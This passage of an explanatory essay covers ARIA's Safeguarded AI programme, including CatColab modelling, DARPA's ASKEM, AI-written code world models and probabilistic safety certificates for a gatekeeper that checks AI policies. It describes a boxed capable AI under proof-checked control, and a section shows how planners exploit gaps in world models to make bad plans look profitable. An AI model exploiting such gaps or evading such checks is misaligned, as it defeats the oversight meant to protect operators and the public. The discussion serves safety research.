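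CatColab builds on AlgebraicJulia, a family of packages for category-theoretic modelling in the programming language Julia. Lynch (2023), in *Composing open dynamical systems I*, explained the problem these packages address. An ecologist who studies 100 species thinks about how pairs of species interact (there are 4,950 possible pairs), but has to give the computer a single system of equations with 100 variables. A colleague who wants to change how foxes affect rabbits in the model has to find the right terms among all the others.

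Ordinary scientific code mixes a model's assumptions with the steps for solving it. Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) distinguishes models from "analysis recipes" for this reason. If a program contains only the recipe, another scientist has to work out from the code what its author assumed about, for example, how a disease behaves. CatColab separates models from analyses on the same principle.

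Much of the early work concerned public health. Baez (2023) writes in *Compositional System Dynamics for Public Health* that Nathaniel Osgood, a computer scientist, helped to lead Canada's COVID-19 modelling. Osgood uses stock-and-flow diagrams, in which a stock is a quantity that builds up, such as the number of infected people, and a flow is a process that changes it, such as recovery. Topos Institute's *Collaborative modelling* lists a 2022 paper by Osgood, Baez, Sophie Libkind and others on joining such diagrams. Libkind later wrote the double operadic theory with Myers, so at least one person worked on both the epidemic models and ARIA's theory of open systems.

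*Compositional System Dynamics* (Li, Patterson, Osgood and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to causal loop diagrams, which show only whether one quantity raises or lowers another. The method stores each diagram as structured data, so software can join it to others or translate it into another form. The institute has also worked with the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University to adapt AlgebraicJulia for managing engineering projects.

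### What DARPA paid for

The US Department of Defense funded this work before ARIA did. In September 2022, its research agency, DARPA (2022), announced the teams for a programme called Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM). They included the Topos Institute, working with the Universities of Florida and Colorado Denver on ways to join, compare and maintain models.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM)* (2021), presented the programme as a response to problems early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Dozens of simulators produced forecasts, but decision-makers couldn't trace the assumptions behind them. Changing the code could take weeks even in the best cases, while knowledge about the virus was changing much faster. DARPA also reported that researchers from the company Galois had used tools from ASKE, a small predecessor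 programme, to adapt national epidemic models to local conditions, so that planners could judge which models best predicted the need for intensive-care beds and ventilators.

ASKEM's tools were to extract models from scientific papers and old code, take them apart, recombine them and run them. For example, a modeller should be able to split an epidemic model of several regions into a model of how the virus spreads and a map of how the regions connect. DARPA also wanted one model to run either as differential equations or as a simulation of individual people. These goals are close to what ARIA later asked of its common framework, but ASKEM put more emphasis on old code and on fitting models to data.

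Uncharted Software built Terarium, the workbench that brought these tools together. DARPA ASKEM's *Integrated HMI System* describes it as a place where modellers can recreate and refine models with little programming.

DARPA planned to test all this carefully. An independent team would set modelling tasks and compare the results with and without the workbench. For COVID-19, forecasts one to four weeks ahead had to beat the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention every week. DARPA also set targets for speed:

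| Task | Predecessor's result | Target, phase 1 | Target, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a model from papers or code | not measured | 10 times faster | 50 times faster |
| Extend or modify a model | 10 times faster | 50 times faster | over 200 times faster |
| Build a simulator for prediction | not measured | 50 times faster | over 200 times faster |

DARPA defined "10 times faster" loosely, as doing in hours to days what used to take days to weeks. The tenfold figure for modifying models comes from DARPA's own account of its earlier programme, and the later figures are only goals. DARPA's public summary, *ASKEM*, gives no test scores and still introduces the expected benefits with "If successful". ASKEM is therefore good evidence that a defence agency wanted models of this kind, but not that they improved forecasts.

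It is also unclear how much Terarium is used. Its public code repository was archived by its owner on 7 April 2025, according to DARPA ASKEM's *Terarium*. That was about 30 months after DARPA announced the teams for a programme planned to last 42 months, but development may have moved elsewhere. Crouch (2025), writing for Uncharted that December, reported that the journal *Science* had featured Terarium as a way to edit complex models without touching their code.

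ASKEM was dual-use in the export-control sense from the beginning. DARPA expected "both civil and military applications" and named Defense Department modelling groups among the intended users. ASKEM was tested on epidemics and space weather (disturbances from the Sun that affect the upper atmosphere), but a military planner can use the same methods to quickly adapt a model of an enemy's supply lines. Topos's work for ARIA therefore continues research that had military backers before ARIA funded it.

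### ARIA's projects in industry

ARIA wanted its application projects to show that safety guarantees can add to the economic value of AI, by demonstrating that operators of real systems do better with a gatekeeper than without one. The 2024 call offered £5.4m to about ten teams for pilot projects ending by March 2026. A second phase, worth just over £8m, would then have paid two to four teams to build working products.

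Teams in the first phase wrote their world models and specifications by hand or found existing ones. They were to start using prototypes of the toolkit in the second phase, which ARIA cancelled. ARIA let the pilots finish and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. But cancelling the second phase removed the step at which several industries would have tried the toolkit, which was probably the best chance of getting evidence on industrial use before the programme ends.

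The best-documented pilot is SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management), which Vilkinsons leads with Ciaran Morinan, HASH's chief technology officer. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the applications that looked most promising. It has since been working with industrial partners on systems that should cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

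In May 2026, Vilkinsons described follow-up projects in chemical and biopharmaceutical supply chains and manufacturing, and invited firms in other industries to take part. Since June, an experimental feature has also linked the toolkit's industrial and scientific parts by letting CatColab import Petri nets from Petrinaut, HASH's editor. A scientist could in principle use it to analyse a HASH factory model in CatColab.

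Neither ARIA nor Vilkinsons gives a figure for money saved, shortages avoided or deliveries made on time, and ARIA's programme page has no measured results from the other pilots. This is partly because ARIA judged teams in the first phase on things like access to data, test problems of increasing difficulty and a believable route to deployment, and a team could do well on all of these without improving deliveries. ARIA did ask for areas where operators already had some method of prediction or control, which would make a fair comparison possible later, but the claim it set out to disprove has not yet been tested.

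### Obstacles to adoption

Evidence that scientists have adopted CatColab is also missing. Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) announced a "pre-alpha" version in October 2024, and the institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) still called it "early alpha" the following May. The institute did not judge it ready for "serious conversations" with experts in other fields until January 2026, starting with a workshop on global health that month.

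The clearest sign of outside use is a set of causal loop diagrams that students in Osgood's epidemiology laboratory built in CatColab (Baez, 2025, *ACT for Public Health*). But Osgood has worked with the developers for years, and the diagrams are examples rather than research that depends on the software. The institute's announcements of its 2026 releases include no user numbers and no examples of policy decisions that relied on CatColab. The software is still immature, so low adoption would be weak evidence against the idea itself, but several obstacles will remain when it matures.

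Like the grid forecaster, scientists usually want a best estimate, whereas a gate needs only a bound. DARPA ASKEM's *Simulating models*, part of Terarium's manual, describes a model that a user has fitted to data as "the best estimate of the state of the world". The reachability check in the household example gives the crudest kind of bound, because it shows only whether an outcome is possible. A hospital that planned for every outcome the check allows would need a bed for everyone in town. If people recovered a hundred times faster, the chance of all four being ill at once would fall from a quarter to about one in 177,000, but the check would give the same result.

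Bounds on probabilities are more informative, but they can still leave out what a scientist wants to know. Suppose doctors know only that the recovery rate is between 0.5 and 2 per day. The chance of all four people being ill at once is then between 10% and 46%. If masks halve the infection rate, the chance is between 3% and 25%. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether masks help, even though masks lower the chance at every possible recovery rate.

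The remedy is to compare the two options at each recovery rate, much as Dalrymple's specification formula compares two controllers. This shows that masks lower the chance by 7 to 21 percentage points. A tool for scientists therefore has to report such comparisons as well as ranges.

The work of formalising a model is harder to avoid. *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 1* (Hosgood, 2026) describes an attempt to rebuild a published model of a respiratory infection as a precise diagram. The model has six equations, for the virus, healthy target cells, infected cells, interferons (proteins that help to fight viruses), B-cells and antibodies. Hosgood, who isn't an immunologist, kept drawing arrows the wrong way round, swapping labels and misspelling names. Hosgood could check the diagram by turning it back into equations and comparing them with the originals, but often made mistakes in that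 step too. In the published post, the infection terms still have their signs reversed, so infection appears to create healthy cells and use up infected ones.

Software can prevent most of these mistakes, and the March release of CatColab added automatic equations and the kind of diagram that Hosgood needed. But two terms of the model didn't fit the rules of the diagram, and Hosgood marked them with warning signs. Hosgood also left out a smoothing term, although it was one of the new ideas in the original paper. The polynomial equations that CatColab gained in June can express the first two terms, but they can't express the smoothing term directly because it involves dividing by a variable. AI systems that draft models may take over much of this work, but somebody still has to decide what to do when part of a model doesn't fit.

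Hosgood's exercise also showed that the equations don't determine what causes what. Three of them have a term that depends only on the number of infected cells, one each for infected cells dying, producing virus and producing interferon. These could be three separate processes, or dying cells could release both virus and interferon in a single process, or any two could be part of one process, with the third separate. All five possible diagrams give exactly the same equations, so no measurement of an untreated infection could distinguish between them.

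A drug that kept infected cells alive would stop the release of virus if cells release it only by dying, but would prolong the release if they produce virus throughout their lives. Hosgood modelled cell death and virus release as separate processes, while admitting to not knowing which diagram was right. For a scientist, arguably the main benefit of a formal model is that a colleague who knows the biology can point to such an assumption and correct it. A gatekeeper needs the correct diagram, because its job is to predict what happens when an AI system intervenes. If the experts disagree, a formal language can be used to record the rival diagrams and compare their predictions, but not to determine which one to trust.

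Scientists also already have tools. Patterson and other CatColab developers know from the history of computing that most users prefer tools with few rules, such as spreadsheets. As Ink & Switch put it, most people "would rather muddle through than risk hitting an immovable wall". They propose keeping strict rules but making them easy to change. In the airline example, a user starts by treating every column as plain text, adds constraints as the data confirms them, and can later reorganise the tables around airports. It is not yet known whether a busy laboratory would find this easier than a spreadsheet, and nobody has reported a trial.

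Specialists' simulators may be even harder to replace. *Agent based modeling of the COVID 19 pandemic in Florida* (Pillai et al., 2024) describes how the group adapted its simulator during the pandemic, which was a "massive undertaking" to do in time. Agent-based models like this one follow individual people, need a lot of data, and are often more detailed than a question like "Should we lockdown?" requires. The group found simpler models more appropriate early on and detailed ones more useful once policy choices became more specific.

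A group in that position would benefit from starting with a simple model and replacing its parts one at a time as evidence came in, which composition is meant to allow. But the group would also have spent years on its existing code, and CatColab can't yet run agent-based models.

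## World models written by AI

Hosgood had trouble with a model of only six equations, which suggests why ARIA never expected people to write large world models alone. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple listed tasks that AI could take over. For the regional grid and its batteries, an AI system would extract physical parameters, such as a cable's rating, from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and pictures of charts. It would propose how to fit them into a set of linked probabilistic models, such as a weather model that feeds a demand model. If a meter reported 3,000 megawatts for a single hour between two hours of 300, the AI would suggest a correction to make the data plausible.

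The AI would also update the model as new measurements arrived and extract models from scientific papers. Its most ambitious task would be to propose a range of possible models from data alone. Experts and AI systems would discuss each component in comment threads, much as programmers review one another's code.

In its April 2025 call, ARIA asked for a world model that people can audit, that agrees with current science, and that predicts the effects of any relevant intervention. The last requirement is hard to meet because a model can fit every past measurement and still be wrong about what a new drug will do. Different diagrams can give the same equations, as Hosgood's five did.

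Under that plan, AI of roughly human level or below would help write the world model. ARIA reserved the most capable AI, kept in a secure box, for finding policies and certificates, where a proof checker would catch its mistakes. Now that ARIA has cancelled its machine-learning work, many users will probably have one frontier model do both jobs. Vilkinsons writes that fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task) once seemed necessary to use the toolkit, but no longer does.

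The best evidence on whether general-purpose AI models can do this work comes from researchers outside the programme, who ask language models to write world models as ordinary computer programs. None of the experiments below used ARIA's toolkit.

### How a language model writes a world model

An agent can ask a language model to predict the result of each action. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) contrasts this with having the language model write a program that makes the predictions. The program gives reproducible answers, and people can inspect, replay and test it separately from the language model.

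Take an invented example, a household battery that holds ten units of energy. The language model gets a short description and some records of past steps, such as "level 4, charge, level 5". It writes a first draft:

```
def step(level, action):
    if action == "charge":
        return level + 1
    if action == "discharge":
        return level - 1
    return level
```

1. A test program runs the draft on every recorded step. In one record, somebody tries to charge a full battery and the level stays at 10. The draft predicts 11.
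2. The test program sends this failure back to the language model, which changes the code so that charging stops at 10.
3. Testing and repair continue until the code reproduces every record or the budget runs out.
4. A planner then takes over. It tries out sequences of actions in the code, adds up what each would earn at tomorrow's electricity prices, and picks the best one it can find.

For games, the planner is usually Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many games from the current position, favouring moves that have gone well so far, and then makes the move that looks best.

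The gatekeeper also uses a loop of drafting, checking and repairing, but its check is a proof that covers every state the world model allows. The check on a world model written by AI is much weaker, because it shows only that the code agrees with the recorded steps.

### WorldCoder and PoE-World

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, let an agent act at random for at least ten steps and then had GPT-4 write Python code to explain what had happened. Repairs to the code often go wrong, so the system kept every draft and chose which one to repair next. It favoured drafts that already explained most of the data, but tried others when repairs kept failing.

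WorldCoder also searched for an optimistic program, meaning one that fitted the data and in which some sequence of actions reached the goal. An agent that has to open a door but has never found the key might therefore write a program in which touching the key earns a reward. That may be false, but it sends the agent towards the key, and the agent can correct the program afterwards.

One of the main tests was Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. The comparison agent, ReAct, uses a language model to reason and choose an action at every step. It had the same prior knowledge of Sokoban but could not play effectively. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, needed more than a million steps to learn puzzles with two boxes.

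WorldCoder also needed fewer calls to the language model, with at most one for each new goal once it had learned the game. In the published version, Tang and colleagues added tests on task planning and had the agent transfer its knowledge to new environments by editing its code. But they considered only worlds without chance or hidden information. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) presented a similar approach a few months after WorldCoder, under the name now generally used, code world models.

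A single program becomes hard to write as the world gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used hundreds of small programs instead. One might state that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. The system combines their predictions by multiplication:

p(next | past) ∝ p₁(next | past)^θ₁ × p₂(next | past)^θ₂ × …

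Each p on the right is the prediction of one small program, and each θ is that program's weight. A program about skulls does not predict walking speed, so it treats all speeds as equally likely and leaves that part of the product unchanged. The system fits the weights to the data and deletes programs whose weight is too low.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari video games, with a demonstration of under 1,000 frames for each. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past a series of hazards to fetch a key. Of the agents tested, only PoE-World's got the key. ReAct and WorldCoder scored zero, as did a standard reinforcement-learning method after 20 million steps. PoE-World's planner succeeded in five of nine attempts, and in four of nine when the researchers changed the map and added enemies.

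In *Pong*, where losing every point gives −21, ReAct scored −20, WorldCoder −17 and PoE-World about −12. The explicit model helped, but the agent still lost badly. Reinforcement learning won by 17 points after 20 million steps.

The learned model was also useful for training agents. An agent that first practised in it needed 200,000 steps in the real game to do better than random play, compared with a million for an agent that had not practised. A world model published for planning or safety checks could therefore also be used to train agents.

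### Board and card games at Google DeepMind

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) made a particularly clean comparison by using the same AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on both sides. Gemini read the rules of a game and the records of five games, then wrote a program that a planner used to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations before each one. The opponent was Gemini choosing its own moves, with the same rules and records.

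The team at Google DeepMind used ten games, including four they invented so that no code for them could be in the training data. The planner with the AI-written program beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten. In the five games without hidden information, it beat Gemini every time and did about as well as a planner that had the true rules.

Hidden information made the task harder. In a card game, the agent also needs code that works out from everything it has seen which cards the opponent could be holding. Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, took an average of 4.4 calls to Gemini. An invented game called Hand of War took 144 and was the only game where the planner did worse than Gemini.

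The method failed to produce an accurate program for gin rummy. After 500 calls, the program still got only about three-quarters of the test transitions right, probably because scoring a hand takes several stages that depend on one another. The planner still beat or matched Gemini, but only because Gemini played very poorly and often forfeited.

These figures come from records that revealed every player's hidden information afterwards. When the records contained only what one player had seen, the programs got worse. For a bargaining game, the code that guesses the hidden information passed every test during development but only 67% of tests on new games. A company modelling its supply chain has much the same problem, because it cannot see its competitors' stock. The planner still beat or matched Gemini under these conditions, so a rather poor model can be good enough to win with, but a safety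 proof needs a more accurate one.

### Whether stronger AI still needs an explicit model

The comparison became less favourable to explicit models in 2026, based on results from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The score, out of 100, depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game.

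In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave an AI coding agent a workspace in which to build a Python model of each game. The agent tested the model against everything it had seen, simplified the code and used the model to plan its actions. A helper program could carry out the plan one action at a time and stop as soon as the game differed from the model's prediction. On the 25 public games, the agent achieved an average score of 58 with GPT-5.5 and 41 with GPT-5.4.

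Those scores did not show whether the Python model was responsible for them. Two months later, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) therefore compared four versions of the agent. The first only had to keep written notes on how the game worked. The second also had to maintain a program. The third also got regular prompts to simplify its program, and the fourth also had a fixed code layout and tools for checking the program against every recorded observation.

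| AI model and reasoning effort | Notes only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not tested | not tested | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not tested | not tested | 98.8 |

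Requiring a program and nothing else made GPT-5.5 perform worse. The version with a checked program came first in every row, but sometimes by very little, and it used roughly two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as notes alone. A better AI model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both the notes version and the checked-program version completed all 183 levels, in 10,111 and 7,758 actions respectively. The human baseline was 17,135 actions.

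The comparison has some weaknesses. Rodionov ran each version once per game, and the games were public before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so those models' training data may have included them. The agent that kept notes did not have to maintain a program, but it could still write and run small ones at any time, so the experiment does not show that a strong AI can do without code.

*AutoHarness* (2026) raises the related objection that writing a complete world model is "unnecessarily onerous" for complex games in which a fairly simple strategy will do. The paper instead has the language model write code to support its own play.

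This matters for dual use because an agent builder with a strong 2026 model may gain only a few points from an explicit world model and pay about three times as much. The extra computing could be worth it where each real action is expensive, as in chemical experiments, since the checked version did the same work with 23% fewer actions at maximum effort. The gatekeeper needs an explicit model regardless of the size of the gain, because nobody can prove anything about a page of notes.

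### Scientific models from data

The rules of most games include the numbers a simulator needs, but a hospital model needs arrival rates, lengths of stay and many other values that can only come from data. *G-Sim* (2025) therefore divides the work of building simulators, in fields such as healthcare and supply chains, between a language model and a separate procedure. The language model proposes the simulator's structure, meaning its parts and what affects what. The procedure then runs the simulator with many different values to find those that match the data. The language model uses the result to revise the structure, and the process repeats.

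G-Sim proposes components, fills in parameters and revises both against data, which comes close to several of the jobs on Dalrymple's list. One of its fitting methods can return a distribution of plausible parameter values, which would suit a forecaster and which a gatekeeper could turn into a range. But the model's structure still comes partly from the language model's training data, so the problem of Hosgood's five diagrams remains.

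*EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) automated more of the process, using a team of AI agents that reviews the literature on an epidemic, derives results mathematically, models the contact network, runs random simulations and writes a scientific article. The team consistently produced complete reports, though a complete and well-written report can still contain a wrong model. Samaei and colleagues compared the team with a single AI agent that had the same tools and instructions, and used both human experts and a language model to grade the work. The comparison tests how to organise AI agents, so it does not show whether an explicit model forecasts better than an AI that simply states its forecast.

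Researchers have paid less attention to reconciling models that disagree. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) notes a gap in research on using language models to find logical inconsistencies between scientific simulators. ARIA would need this capability whenever two teams had modelled the same hospital differently.

### How planners exploit errors in a model

The household battery shows the main danger, which is that a planner can exploit mistakes the tests missed. Suppose the real battery overheats and shuts down for a day if somebody charges it at full power for three hours running. Its owner has never done this, so no record shows it, and a program that leaves it out passes every test. A planner set up to buy cheap electricity at night and sell it at breakfast may well choose three hours at full power as the most profitable plan. Ordinary charging would never have exposed the mistake, but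 the planner searches for the highest profit, and the mistake makes a bad plan look profitable.

Small random errors also cause problems. Suppose 100 charging schedules would all earn the same amount, and a model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of £1,000. On average, the schedule that looks best will appear to earn about £2,500 more than it really does. With 10,000 schedules, the overestimate rises to about £3,850. A more thorough search therefore increases the overestimate unless the model also improves.

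*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured how a missing rule affects play in a small board game, where a tiebreak based on the remaining pieces applies if the game reaches its move limit. The tiebreak decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. A program without the rule got every transition right in the random games used to test it, and at least 98% of the positions that the planner visited. Yet the planner won only 40.4% of games with that program, compared with 49.5% with the true rules. These figures come from an agent that Aguilar Martín altered by hand to play like the incomplete program, but AI-written programs missing the same rule lost at least as much.

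Aguilar Martín describes the risk with a formula:

danger = cost × (1 − r)^N

Here r is the chance that a random game triggers the missing rule, N is the number of games in the test, and the cost is the fall in win rate caused by the mistake, in this case 9.1 percentage points. The factor (1 − r)^N is the chance that no test game triggers the rule. With r at 2.5%, a test of five games would miss the rule 88% of the time, and a test of 200 games only 0.6%. Lehrach and colleagues used five games, but they also gave Gemini the full written rules, so a rule would go unnoticed in this way only if it were missing from both.

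Aguilar Martín tried several ways of adding more examples to fix the program, including some aimed at the missing rule, but the language models never worked out what it was. They encoded only the rules in their instructions. This probably reflects the set-up more than AI in general, since Rodionov's agents worked out the rules of whole games without any description. Unlike the models in Aguilar Martín's study, however, those agents could experiment.

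Testing the positions a good player would reach worked better. In a game called Beacon, which Aguilar Martín designed to show the problem at its worst, a faulty program written by hand passed all 8,156 checks from random games and then lost every game it played. When one of the 2,000 random games in the test was replaced with a game by a competent player, four of 8,190 checks failed, which exposed the fault. But this kind of test compares the program with the true rules, which a grid operator doesn't have.

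Grid records have much the same gap as random games. Cautious operators run the grid, so the records contain few examples of the states an optimising agent might push it into. If a dangerous combination of faults occurs on one day in 10,000, there is a 69% chance that ten years of daily records contain no example of it.

The gatekeeper does not remove the problem, because the certificate refers to the same world model as the plan. A deliberately vague model helps more. If engineers specify that the battery may do anything after two hours at full power, the planner cannot exploit a false assumption about what happens next, and no plan that relies on a third hour can pass the check.

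Code world models lack that kind of caution. WorldCoder prefers optimistic programs, which is the wrong bias for a gate. PoE-World's predictions are often vague, but they are not guaranteed to include the real outcome. Piriyakulkij and colleagues sharpened them with learned constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. This raised the planner's successes in *Montezuma's Revenge* from two in nine to five in nine, although the accuracy of the predictions rose only from 30% to 31%. Nine attempts is a small sample, but the result fits Aguilar Martín's finding that average accuracy is a poor predictor of a planner's performance. A gate could not safely rely on such constraints, because one learned from a short demonstration might rule out something that can happen.

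### From games to grids and supply chains

The results apply best to turning written rules into a model, which suits the well-understood systems that ARIA preferred. A warehouse with a reordering policy, fixed delivery days and a shelf life for each drug is fairly similar to a board game with a rulebook. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled most of its rulebooks in 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. Its difficulty with gin rummy suggests that procedures with many dependent stages, such as the rules for settling payments in an electricity market, may be harder to model, although a 2026 model might well handle both.

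Conjecturing a model from observations carries over less well from games to power grids. In a game, a single wrong square shows that the model is wrong. Power grid measurements are noisy, so a program that predicts 300 megawatts when the meter reads 301 may be right. The test therefore has to allow for some error, and a wrong model can pass if its errors are small enough. The agents in ARC-AGI-3 could also experiment, whereas nobody will let an AI cause a blackout to test a model. Even PoE-World relied on software to pick out the objects on the screen rather than starting from raw data, and the researchers had to patch that software by hand for each game.

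Auditing could be a bigger obstacle. PoE-World produced more than 4,000 lines of code for *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a model of a national grid would presumably need far more. Rodionov's prompts to simplify the code raised scores in three of four settings, so simpler code may help AI agents as well as human readers. However, the study did not test whether people could find mistakes in it. None of the game experiments required ranges of probabilities or calculations of counterfactual harm, both of which the gate needs.

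A toolkit like ARIA's could catch some errors that testing on samples would miss, because a proof checker can establish, for every possible state, that stock never falls below zero or that no patients are lost from the model when they move between wards. But language models may be worse at writing in a new language. Piriyakulkij and colleagues got much better results when they asked language models for simple Python instead of programs with explicit probabilities, presumably because the models' training data contained far more Python. At first, it will contain even less of ARIA's language. Good error messages from the proof checker might partly make up for this.

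Aguilar Martín concludes that completing the description works better than adding examples, which favours one item on Dalrymple's list, conversations with experts. The game experiments did not test such conversations, because the AI worked from a fixed description or from none at all, with no expert to supply missing details.

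## Certificates and the training of agents that satisfy them

Once experts and AI systems have written a world model, the gatekeeper needs a policy that is safe in that model and a certificate that covers every starting state and every sequence of chance events.

### How one function can limit a risk

The classic certificate in control engineering is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, like the energy of a marble rolling around a bowl. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how engineers usually build these functions by hand, often from the physics of the system. With such a function, they don't need to solve a system's equations to show that it will settle.

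A barrier certificate similarly proves that a system can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one. It is a function whose value is low in every starting state and high in every unsafe state, and never rises as the system moves.

Chance complicates this, because one unlucky minute can push almost any such quantity up. For random systems, mathematicians require only that the quantity doesn't rise on average, and they call it a supermartingale. Let V(x) be its value in state x. The conditions for a 1% limit on risk are:

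- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every state where the system can start
- V(x) ≥ 100 in every unsafe state
- wherever V(x) is below 100, the average of V after the next step is at most V(x)

If all four hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who enters a casino with £1, can't borrow, and plays only games that are fair or favour the house. If the gambler had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, stopping at that point would leave them with more than £1 on average, which is impossible with such games. With a threshold of λ instead of 100, the limit is 1/λ.

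In an invented example, a battery is three degrees too warm and a controller is cooling it. Each minute, the temperature falls by one degree with probability 2/3 and rises by one degree with probability 1/3. The job ends when the excess reaches zero, and the battery is unsafe at an excess of ten. Let k be the excess and V = 2^(k−3), so that V is 1 at the start and 2⁷ = 128 at ten degrees. Each minute V doubles with probability 1/3 or halves with probability 2/3, and since 2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1, its expected value stays at 1. The chance of overheating is therefore at most 1/128, or 0.78%. The exact figure is 0.68%. V is harder to find than to check, because the check takes only a line of arithmetic.

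No function could meet the four conditions if the battery stayed in service at its normal temperature and the same random steps went on forever, because a long enough run of bad luck would eventually take it to ten degrees. In its April 2025 call, ARIA asked for "finite-horizon safety guarantees", which cover a limited period.

### Training a policy and its certificate together

Few people could write V by hand for a neural-network policy. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) trained a second neural network to serve as V. They studied reach-avoid tasks like the battery's, in which a system has to reach a target without entering an unsafe state on the way. For these tasks, V has to fall on average by at least some fixed amount at every step before the target. Because V never goes below zero, it can't keep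 falling this way forever, so the system must eventually reach the target or fail.

Training runs in a loop between a learner, which adjusts the networks, and a verifier, which checks them:

1. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a first version of the policy by trial and error.
2. The learner adjusts the policy and V together. It incurs a penalty wherever V is above 1 at the start, below λ in an unsafe state, or not falling fast enough in between.
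3. The verifier lays a grid over the possible states and checks whether V falls, on average, by a little more than necessary at each grid point. Neither the system nor the networks can change faster than a known rate, so this margin also covers all the states between the points. For the starting and unsafe states, the verifier calculates the highest and lowest values that V can take in each cell of the grid.
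4. Any point that fails is a counterexample. It joins the training data, and the learner tries again.
5. The loop ends when the verifier finds no counterexample or the time runs out.

Training also penalises steep networks, because a flatter function lets the verifier use a coarser grid. Since training changes both networks, the policy can drift towards behaviour that is easier to certify. A battery controller might learn to charge more slowly than it safely could, because slower charging is easier to prove safe.

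Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three control tasks. It can train a policy from scratch, check a fixed policy, or fine-tune one that fails the check. In principle, a developer can therefore add the guarantee to an existing agent.

### What the method can handle

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) tested a longer task. An agent had to cross a square floor divided into nine rooms, between opposite corners, without touching a wall, while random noise disturbed every step. The agent's state consisted only of the two numbers giving its position. With a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sometimes hit a wall, and the loop failed to produce any guarantee for the whole journey.

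The researchers then split the journey into trips between rooms and gave the loop up to four hours for each. It certified nine trips, with guaranteed success rates between 57.7% and 75.1%. The best complete route consisted of three trips with guaranteed rates of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33%.

That figure is a lower limit, and the true success rate was probably much higher, since none of the plotted runs touched a wall. But a gatekeeper can rely only on the certificate, which is compatible with the agent failing up to two times in three. Because the guarantees for each leg are multiplied together, longer tasks need a stronger guarantee on each leg. A 99% guarantee over 20 legs requires about 99.95% on each.

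Žikelić and colleagues also improved the calculation. If V shrinks on average by a constant factor γ at each step, and the system needs at least N steps to reach danger, the chance of failure is at most γ^N/λ instead of 1/λ. For the battery, V = 1.9^(k−3) shrinks by about 1.6% a minute. Its value at ten degrees is only 89, which by itself gives a limit of 1.12%, but overheating takes at least seven minutes, and seven steps of shrinkage lower the limit to 1.0%. The gain is larger when N is larger. In one of the paper's examples with λ = 100, the guaranteed probability of safety rises from 99% to almost 99.9%.

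The grid is harder to improve because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the verifier needs 1,000 points along each dimension, a system with two dimensions needs a million points and one with ten needs 10³⁰. Researchers have been looking for other ways to check certificates. *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses parallel enumeration to certify a common type of deep neural network exactly, and *LLM2Cert* (2026) has language models write certificates for a solver or proof assistant to check. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) aims to certify as much as possible of the region from which a system returns to rest, and demonstrates its conditions on numerical examples. It also describes recent work that trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together and verifies them on graphics processors. The limits that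 applied in 2023 may therefore have changed considerably.

The approach closest to ARIA's toolkit is to certify small parts and then join them. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), which ARIA funded, shows how to do this. Each part comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Whoever connects the parts only has to check that the guarantees, together with what is known about the outside world, imply every part's assumptions.

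For Lyapunov functions, the check involves quantities as well as logic. Suppose φ₁ measures the excess heat in a battery, φ₂ the excess heat in its cabinet, and a the heat arriving from outside:

rate of change of φ₁ ≤ −φ₁ + a

rate of change of φ₂ ≤ −φ₂ + ½φ₁

Adding the two lines gives:

rate of change of (φ₁ + φ₂) ≤ −½φ₁ − φ₂ + a

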